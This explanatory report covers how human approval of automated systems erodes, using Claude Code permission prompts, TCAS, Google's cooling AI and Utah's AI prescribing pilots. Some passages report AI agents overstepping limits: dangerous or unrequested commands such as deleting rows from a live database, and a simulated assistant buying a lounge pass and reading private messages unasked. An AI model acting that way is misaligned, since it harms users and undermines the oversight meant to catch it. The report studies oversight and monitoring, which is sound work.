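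Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check that Anthropic had built to review commands in place of the user blocked 937 of the 1,053 cases (89.0%). The published figures include the overlap between the refusals and the blocks.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

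Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone would have stopped, but only six commands (0.6 percentage points) more than the check alone. Every tester would have had to keep answering prompts throughout the session to stop those six.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed. If they had been as likely to refuse those as any others, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. They stopped six, probably because some commands were hard for both the testers and the check to recognise as dangerous.

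Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but the later group may also have included more careless people, because testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often. Even the early rate is low, so shorter sessions alone would not have made the prompts an effective safeguard.

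The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers whose own files are at stake might be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the check and published the comparison, and it benefits if customers let the agent run for longer. The 89% also leaves out how often the check blocks harmless commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would score 100%.

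People can do much better in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant handling email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

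Yan's participants and the professional testers had different tasks, so the result does not show that lay people are better supervisors. The requests in Yan's study were in plain language, more than a third were objectionable, and the whole study took participants only about 11 minutes. The testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of technical ones. An unwanted lounge pass is also more a matter of preference than of danger. Still, the result is some evidence that people do not simply approve whatever they see, and it suggests that the wording of prompts and the rarity of bad requests matter a great deal.

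Yan also let 35 people set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. Participants mostly postponed their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. They blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, a smaller share than people who had set no rules. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

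Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions in which people approved the actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the automated check. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose which mode to work in, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is overall.

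On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. Developers who follow that advice will return to manual review for the most dangerous work, perhaps after weeks of relying on the automated check.

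## Advice deliberately turned into control in cockpits, data centres and prescribing

Anthropic told its customers when it replaced their approval with an automated check, and it published figures to justify the change. Aviation regulators, Google and the state of Utah have also openly given automated systems authority that people used to hold. The Swedish trial did the same by using an AI's score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. The amount of testing before each handover varied widely.

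### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

TCAS, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, is the last protection against a mid-air collision when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how soon another aircraft will be at its closest. It first issues a traffic advisory, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger remains, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend, level off or keep to certain vertical speeds, but never to turn. The resolution advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest.

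When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The first unit to choose a direction sends its choice to the other, which must then choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which changes. The two advisories form a joint plan, which may fail if either crew flies against it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter carrying two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two stations alone, and maintenance had disabled the conflict warning on his screen. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's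 crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories, and all 71 people died.

The Boeing and the Tupolev collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, roughly that distance would have separated them. If both crews had followed TCAS, the gap would probably have been larger. Either plan could have worked, but the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. In the other cases so far, a second judgement made independently of the machine would have made people safer, but with TCAS, one crew's independent judgement can cancel the other crew's correct response.

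The Tupolev's crew had some reason to put the controller first. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found in their 2004 report that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid, and the equipment maker's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. Because TCAS issues orders, crews needed a clear rule for when those orders conflicted with a controller's, and they did not have one. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. About 100 people were hurt in the sudden manoeuvre.

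In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. They may refuse only if following it would endanger the aircraft. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, gives nearby terrain and a stall as examples of such greater dangers. American crews may also decline an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Later TCAS software reverses its advisories more readily when one aircraft isn't following the plan.

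The 2003 rule gave TCAS authority over both pilots and controllers, which on paper made its advisories close to orders. It did not connect TCAS to the aircraft's controls.

### Why the compliance figures differ

In practice, pilots often don't follow TCAS resolution advisories correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. The study was done for Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. It checked the aircraft's vertical speed 8, 12 and 16 seconds into the first advisory of each encounter, excluding advisories that lasted less than eight seconds.

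| Time after the advisory | Advisories assessed | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 4% |
| 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The number falls because some advisories ended before the later checks. Citing the same project, Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* states that crews reacted correctly in 58.7% of cases. That happens to be close to the figure in the last row, but the rest of the breakdown differs. Airbus puts responses that fell short of the target at 29.8%, and those in which the crew did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way at 11.5% combined. In the last row, overreactions and opposite responses alone total 31%.

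The 58.7% almost certainly comes from Method B, which Eurocontrol added in 2021 after receiving comments on its first results. The original Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed at a fixed moment. Method B allows the pilot five seconds to react and then assumes a realistic rate of acceleration, so a crew still on the way to the required speed can count as complying.

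That allowance matters a great deal when the test is eight seconds. A level aircraft told to descend at 1,500 feet a minute needs about 3.1 seconds to reach that speed at the standard acceleration of a quarter of *g*. Adding a five-second reaction time brings the total to 8.1 seconds, so a pilot who does exactly what the designers expect fails the test. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when the advisory arrives needs about 11 seconds in total.

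Many of the "opposite" responses were probably just late. Of the responses to 759 advisories to level off, Method A classed 315 as opposite after eight seconds but only 132 after 12 seconds. Just 64 of these advisories ended in between, so at least 119 crews who seemed to be going the wrong way at eight seconds no longer did at 12. Radar delays add to the uncertainty, because the tracking software updates only every four seconds. The summary *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* leaves open which method is better for judging pilots and suggests that recordings from the aircraft could settle it.

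So the 38% isn't the share of pilots who obey TCAS, but slow reactions don't fully explain why it is so low. Crews followed about 24% of climb and descend advisories correctly after eight seconds and 26% after 12. Even in Airbus's figures, which seem to allow for reaction time, only 33.7% of responses were correct. Advisories that lasted 16 seconds had the worst result, at 19%, but this comparison is unfair to pilots because an advisory may last longer when the crew doesn't respond.

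TCAS is thus the clearest case of under-reliance in aviation, and false alarms are a likely cause. About two thirds of the advisories were to level off. Drozdowski and Michalski explain in *What's Going On Up There?* that these often occur when controllers have separated the aircraft properly. TCAS calculates the risk from each aircraft's present path, so it does not take into account that a fast-climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another. A pilot who knows that the aircraft will level off may regard the advisory as a nuisance.

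That can't be the whole explanation, because pilots followed level-off advisories much more often than advisories to climb or descend, which are more likely to involve a real conflict but usually require a bigger change of path. Pilots also disregarded many climb advisories at high altitude, which doesn't fit the popular explanation that pilots near the ground can see the other aircraft and decide for themselves. The pilots' association IFALPA, quoted by FlightGlobal, warns that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on the display.

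Inexperience may be part of the reason. Drozdowski and Michalski calculated that one advisory occurred every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year in such airspace would receive one about every eight years. An advisory changes to a stronger or opposite one when the first manoeuvre isn't working, and crews failed to follow the changed advisory correctly in over half of roughly 30 cases.

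It is harder to say how much danger this caused. The earlier article said the study could not determine whether non-compliance made flying less safe, while the 2022 report found that aircraft passed further apart when their crews followed the advisory correctly. Few of these encounters would have ended in a collision whatever the crew did. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the controllers' and pilots' associations, nevertheless called the trend "alarming" and recommended more training.

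### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus chose to connect TCAS to the autopilot. A traffic advisory arms a special mode, and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the permitted range, which avoids both a weak response and an excessive one. When the danger has passed, it takes the aircraft back towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet a minute. The pilot can leave the autopilot on and monitor it, fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance on the display, or disconnect both the autopilot and the guidance and use the older procedure.

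If the crew does nothing, an ordinary TCAS advisory is not followed, but the automatic version carries it out. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the system from level 4, where it suggests an action, to about level 6, where it acts unless someone objects.

In 2011, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* modelled the idea for all types of aircraft, not just Airbus models. It simulated encounters with varying proportions of aircraft carrying TCAS and varying rates of compliance. Automatic responses brought significant safety benefits under every combination, provided the autopilot responded within four seconds.

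The modellers also tried issuing advisories three seconds later than usual and having the autopilot respond two seconds after that. This made TCAS more compatible with air traffic control, presumably because more conflicts resolved before an advisory was issued. But a pilot who had to fly such an advisory by hand would also have three seconds less, so the change would make it harder to return the task to pilots. A system designed around a fast automatic response may leave too little time for a person to take over.

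Pilots don't always let the autopilot finish an avoidance manoeuvre. In the simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that automatic execution increased the share of runs in which the aircraft complied fully, but greatly reduced compliance with crossing climbs, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other one's altitude. The autopilot would have flown these climbs if left alone, so some pilots must have disconnected it. Climbing towards the altitude of the aircraft you are trying to avoid looks wrong, even when the geometry makes it the better escape.

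Their results also show that the compliance rate depends heavily on how it is measured. Pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme was effective, so automation is not the only remedy for under-reliance.

Crews appear to accept the automatic mode in service. Airbus, which sells the function, analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. The evidence is weaker than the number of flights suggests. If the flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as frequent as in Eurocontrol's data, there would have been only about 160 advisories, and probably fewer because long-haul aircraft spend much of their time in less crowded airspace. Crews did not necessarily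 disobey the other 9%, since they may have switched the autopilot off and followed the advisory by hand.

One risk of automatic execution is that an autopilot connected to TCAS will carry out a false advisory unless the crew steps in, whereas the crews described earlier had to act on false warnings themselves. Airbus also offers a function that prevents some unnecessary advisories. If a traffic advisory sounds when the aircraft is close to its target altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent, so TCAS no longer predicts a conflict.

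Retrofitting has been slow. When Airbus published its account, just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had automatic execution switched on, although many others already had the necessary equipment. Crews on a mixed fleet therefore need to know both procedures. Airbus cites advice to practise them at least once every three years, which is more often than most pilots will meet a real advisory.

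### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres use a lot of electricity to cool their servers. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling plant, which operators applied. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

The same account equates this with a 15% reduction in overall power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. That can't be right, because Google's average PUE was already about 1.12, and a 15% cut would bring it below 1, the theoretical minimum. The 15% must refer to the overhead, the 0.12 above 1. The saving was still valuable, but it was less than 2% of the data centre's electricity use.

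By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced the change for DeepMind and Google. The operators had in effect asked for it. They had learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the load over more cooling equipment was more efficient, but Packt Hub reports that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision.

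According to ITWeb, the new system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system selects the one that should use the least energy while staying within its safety limits. A separate control system at the data centre checks the chosen settings before applying them. At one decision every five minutes, the system makes 288 a day. If Google had kept a person approving each one, the operator would have faced a stream of prompts much like a coding agent's, nearly all of them harmless.

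Gamble and Gao list several other safeguards. The AI estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. Operators set the AI's operating limits, which Google deliberately made narrower than the equipment could tolerate, giving up some possible savings. If the AI loses contact with the site or breaks a limit, the site returns to its ordinary automatic rules. Operators can also switch off AI control at any time.

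The fallback is another automatic controller, so operators don't have to take over by hand within seconds, using skills that have faded. This avoids one of Bainbridge's main objections. But operators still need to recognise when the AI is performing badly without breaking any limit, for instance by slowly wearing out a pump, and they will have less practice at that if they no longer choose the settings.

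Under direct control, energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data. The 30% probably comes from different sites and comparisons than the 40% the AI saved as an adviser, so the two figures don't show that it did worse in control. The rise may not be entirely due to learning, since cooling takes less energy in cold weather and nine months don't cover a full year. Google's 2016 test was better in this respect because its published results included a day on which operators turned the recommendations on and off and energy use changed accordingly.

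*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings from a later Google and DeepMind system, which cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. These figures suggest that the first results from Google's own data centres are a poor guide to what another owner would save. They don't show that the method had become worse, because the buildings and their existing controls were different.

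At least one Google project started with direct control instead of advice. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning system that regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor effectively and safely after only a few hours. Temperatures change slowly enough for such a system to correct small mistakes, and sensors show the result within minutes. A long advisory period matters more where errors are hard to see or undo.

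### Utah's prescribing pilots

A Utah state office can suspend certain state rules so that a company can try out an AI service. In January 2026 it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The system can issue renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new medicine, change the treatment or renew controlled drugs. A similar pilot with Legion Health covers some psychiatric medicines, according to DevStyleR.

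Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may renew that class alone. After that, doctors review a random sample of about 10%. When the pilot was announced, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April, writing that it had learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that unclear cases must go to a doctor and that patients and pharmacists can ask for one. It kept the pilot running and promised to involve the board more in future.

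About three months into the pilot, doctors were still authorising every prescription renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic classed its system's disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

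The absence of reported incidents is reassuring about the first phase, in which a doctor could stop any mistake. It is much weaker evidence about renewals without a doctor, because it shows that the doctor and the AI were safe together, just as a low crash rate for a supervised car reflects both the car and its driver.

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that doctors review the prescriptions in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

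At each stage, a mistake can go unnoticed for longer. In the first, the doctor can stop it before the patient receives anything. In the second, the doctor finds it later, though ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says the reviews are daily, so a patient should not use the wrong cream for long. In the third, a mistake outside the sample may come to light only if the patient complains.

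The potential harm is also limited. The service is for adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral medicines. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. But clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation, and seeing a recommendation before choosing a treatment themselves may make them more likely to agree with it.

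### What 100 or 500 clean cases can rule out

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any error rate that would give this result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is therefore the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

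| Clean cases in a row | Error rates ruled out | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 90% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5% |

Even after a perfect first stage at Nolla, therefore, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3% of prescriptions. A perfect record up to the 500th patient would lower that limit to about 0.6%. A perfect record over Doctronic's 250 renewals per class of drug would give a limit between the two. These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

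Whether an error rate of 0.6% is good enough depends on the error. That rate might be acceptable for prescribing a cream that irritates the skin for a few days, especially if the alternative is a long wait or no treatment, but not for missing a skin cancer. The pilot would need about 30,000 cases without an error to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

A clean record is also unlikely if "clean" means that the doctor agrees every time. With 96% agreement, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%. Even if only serious errors count, one error among the first 100 patients would raise the limit from 3% to about 4.7%, and one among 500 would raise it from 0.6% to about 0.9%. A useful plan would specify beforehand which errors count and how many would stop the pilot from moving to its next stage.

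The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, 100 cases with no reported errors rule out error rates above 6%, not 3%, and 500 rule out rates above 1.2%. Radiologists and physicians in the earlier experiments missed many errors in automated advice, so that assumption is optimistic. The reviewers may not be entirely independent either, since Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

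The first 500 patients also may not resemble the next 5,000. People who sign up early for an AI prescription may be younger, healthier or more comfortable taking clear photographs. Changing the software would weaken the evidence too, because the earlier cases tested the earlier version.

Doctors have to review a sample of prescriptions to catch errors that these stages miss. If an error occurs in one prescription in 1,000 and doctors review 10% of prescriptions, as in Doctronic's plan, they will see it about once in every 10,000 prescriptions. A cheap service with many users may soon issue that many, but by then about nine other patients will have had the same error without review.

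### What justified each handover, and how it can be reversed

| Handover | Main evidence or reason | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS takes precedence over the controller | Accident and near miss caused by conflicting instructions | Pilot refuses if following would endanger the aircraft |
| Autopilot flies the advisory | Simulated encounters and poor manual compliance | Pilot disconnects it and flies by hand |
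| AI controls Google's cooling | Recommendations that operators had carried out since 2016 | Ordinary automatic rules, at any time |
| AI prescribes acne treatment | Company's agreement figures and outside review of the design | Doctor's review, reduced in stages |

Google's system was the easiest of the three to test. It makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and sensors measure the temperature and energy use after each one. However, successive decisions are too similar to count as independent tests. Years of airline flying produce few collision-avoidance advisories and almost no collisions, so designers had to rely on simulation. Utah's pilot programmes will produce a useful number of real cases, but someone will have to find out whether each prescription was right.

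All these systems can be switched off, but the consequences differ. Google would mainly lose energy savings. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot during an advisory has only seconds to fly the manoeuvre correctly, and may never have done so outside a simulator. An airline can turn off the automatic mode across its fleet and return to manual responses, with the level of compliance that Eurocontrol measured. Returning precedence to controllers would be much harder, because every airline and controller would have to change together. A change in only some countries would recreate the confusion that led to Überlingen.

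A prescription can be stopped, but a patient may already have used the medicine. AI prescribing itself could also become harder to undo if clinics stop offering appointments for routine acne or renewals because the AI handles them. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the Doctronic pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook". Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, says the AI in Nolla's pilot may still need permission from the FDA if it counts as a medical device, because Utah can suspend only its own rules.

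Utah did limit its contract with Nolla to 12 months, after which someone must decide whether to extend it. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's output, which gives the company a reason to look for errors that its reviewers miss. The contract also provides for state-vetted auditors to receive patient data with names removed, so Utah need not depend on the company's own agreement figures when it considers an extension.

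## Why people stop checking and organisations let them

Utah set out in a contract what Nolla's AI may decide and for how long. No such document existed in the cases where advice became control by accident, and the person who was supposed to check the advice remained responsible. The table compares the main cases.

| System | Intended role | Role in practice | Who made the change | Did users trust it? | What followed |
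|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post Office accounts | Keep branches' books | Evidence of theft | Management | Management did | 736 wrongful prosecutions |
| Buncefield alarms | Warn of overfilling | Signal to stop filling | Supervisors, with no procedure against it | Several signs that they didn't | Explosion, more than 40 injured |
| Older mammography CAD | Second look after a full reading | Possibly a guide to where to look | Individual radiologists | Novices more than experts, by one account | No clear benefit |
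| Tesla Autopilot | Assist an attentive driver | Drive while the driver looked away | Drivers, within limits Tesla chose | Often, though one knew of a recurring fault | Fatal crashes and a recall |
| VioGén | Recommend a risk level | Often settle the level of protection | Police rules and workload | Unclear | Some women with low ratings were killed |
| SCHUFA score | Inform lenders | Settle nearly all low-scoring applications | Lenders | Apparently | Court treated the score as a decision |
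| Coding agents | Act once a developer approves | Act after a routine click | Developers, then Anthropic openly | Mixed | Automated check became the default |
| TCAS | Back up the controller | Take precedence over the controller | ICAO, openly | Pilots often don't follow it | Clearer rules, patchy compliance |
| Google's cooling AI | Recommend settings | Choose settings | Google, openly | Operators wanted the change | Energy savings |

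In the accidental cases, the software stayed the same while people's use of it changed. Checking took some effort every time and rarely found a problem, and people could usually finish the job without checking. Their trust in the software varied much more from case to case. Buncefield's supervisors relied on a gauge they doubted, while pilots often fail to follow TCAS even though it has had formal authority since 2003.

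In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat over-reliance as a result of excessive trust, but also note that people rely on systems to save time and reduce their workload. They had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three agreed. By that measure, over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of reported incidents from 2015 to 2025. Collections of failures, including the table above, leave out everyone who relied on a machine without checking and came to no harm.

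### When a check is worth the time

Whether to check an output depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that it is wrong, the chance *d* that a check finds the error, the loss *L* if the error gets through, and the cost *c* of checking. A check saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes a caseworker two minutes and finds half of all errors, and each missed error takes 600 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time overall when *p*, the probability that the advice is wrong, is above 2 ÷ (0.5 × 600), or about 0.67%.

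| Aid's error rate | Does checking pay? | Errors that get through | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Yes | 0.35% | 4.1 minutes |
| 0.6% | No | 0.6% | 3.6 minutes |
| 0.3% | No | 0.3% | 1.8 minutes |

When the aid's error rate falls from 0.7% to 0.6%, the caseworker stops checking, and the share of cases with an undetected error rises by about 70%. That share returns to its old level only when the aid's error rate falls to 0.35%. The caseworker is still right to stop, because the average time lost to checks and errors falls from 4.1 to 3.6 minutes per case.

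That conclusion changes if other people bear most of the loss. If only a tenth of it falls on the caseworker, *L* is 60 minutes for the caseworker, and checking is worthwhile to them only when the aid is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. With an aid that is wrong 5% of the time, a two-minute check saves 15 minutes on average, but only 1.5 of those minutes are the caseworker's. A woman whose VioGén rating is too low bears far more of the loss than the officer who accepts it. But some drivers stop watching even though they risk their own lives, so the division of losses can't be the whole explanation.

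People also have to guess *p*, and their own experience can mislead them. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time, three times the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile in the first example, a check that catches half the errors will find one in only 1% of cases. More than a third of the people who checked 100 cases would find no errors. Those who then stopped checking would also stop learning how often the aid was wrong.

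In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) attribute poor choices of this kind to three causes. Operators may not realise they have an alternative, may misjudge what each option is worth, or may knowingly choose the worse one. A lucky run of checks that find no errors leads to misjudgement. In the US Army experiments, the students who bet on their own answers after learning that the computer was far more accurate seem to have knowingly chosen the worse option.

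The chance of finding an error, *d*, can also fall. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, argues that reviewers lose the practice they need to recognise mistakes. If *d* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the caseworker's threshold would double to 1.3%, so a less skilled reviewer would also have less reason to check.

### Effort and the right to decide

An employer might hope to keep people attentive by leaving the final decision to them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines when that works. In its model, an employee and an AI both try to find out what several projects are worth. The AI may fail, in which case it recommends nothing. The employee is more likely to succeed with more effort. Whichever has the authority to decide picks a project if it knows the values, and otherwise accepts the other's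 suggestion.

The employer and the employee have different favourites, and the AI recommends the employer's. The employer gets a share α of its best possible result from the employee's favourite, and the employee gets a share β of their best possible result from the employer's. If *b* is what the employee gains from their own favourite, they increase their effort until its marginal cost equals

- (1 − β*E*)*b* if the employee decides;
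- (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI decides.

When the AI decides, the employee's work matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. When the employee decides, they still benefit from the work if the AI has an answer, because they can choose the option they prefer instead. Employees therefore try at least as hard when they have authority as when the AI has it, but in both cases they try less hard as the AI improves.

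A worked example with α = 0.9, β = 0.5, *b* = 1 and an effort cost of *e*²/2 shows the size of the effect. The results are shares of the employer's best possible outcome.

| AI finds the answer | Employee finds it, if the employee decides | Employee finds it, if the AI decides | Result if the employee decides | Result if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
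| 30% of the time | 85% | 70% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 60% of the time | 70% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 90% of the time | 55% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

An AI that finds the answer 60% of the time leaves this employer worse off than no AI, because the employee's loss of effort outweighs the AI's help. With the employee in charge, the AI must find the answer 90% of the time before the employer does as well as it would with no AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may do better with a less reliable AI, even when a more reliable one is available. The employer may even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards choices the employee dislikes, because the employee then works harder to avoid them.

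Few hospitals would want to tell a patient that they had deliberately chosen the weaker software. The result also depends on an assumption, not a measurement, of how strongly people's effort responds to the AI's quality. In the basic model, the AI gives either the right answer or none, so the whole loss comes from people who don't look for themselves. Adding wrong advice to the model would introduce errors of commission, in which people follow that advice.

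In the model, a rule that leaves an employee formally in charge motivates them only if they would choose differently from the AI. If the AI is designed to pursue the outcome the employee wants, β is 1 and the employee's effort is the same whoever decides. A driver wants to avoid hitting the barrier and a driver-assistance system is designed to avoid it, so formal authority gives the driver no extra reason to watch the road. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

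### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which candidates deserved an interview. Some recruiters worked alone. The others each had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

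The first 12 applications were for practice. The table covers the other 32 and includes only recruiters who passed an attention check. Its figures for accuracy and time are the average for recruiters without an AI plus the estimated effect of each AI. The score out of 10 also reflects the recruiter's confidence.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
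|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 53.1% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Nearly 100% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The clearest difference is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, although they didn't open significantly more of the candidate's details. The evidence that the better AI made recruiters less accurate is much weaker. The gap of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5), and the gap in the score out of 10 is borderline (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06).

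Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures, which is that recruiters needed to rely on the 85% AI more. On its own, it would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points better than the recruiters who used it. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, so the wording may have affected how hard people worked.

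Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that someone who makes the effort always gets the right answer, but recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. The checking formula also leaves out checks that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When people are less accurate than the aid and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, more checking makes the results worse.

The follow rates are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If recruiters rejected 47% of the 75%-accurate AI's recommendations and were still right 75% of the time, they must have rejected about 24 of every 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of every 75 right ones. People who are right 72% of the time when working alone could hardly spot errors that well, so "following" may mean something stricter than agreeing with the AI.

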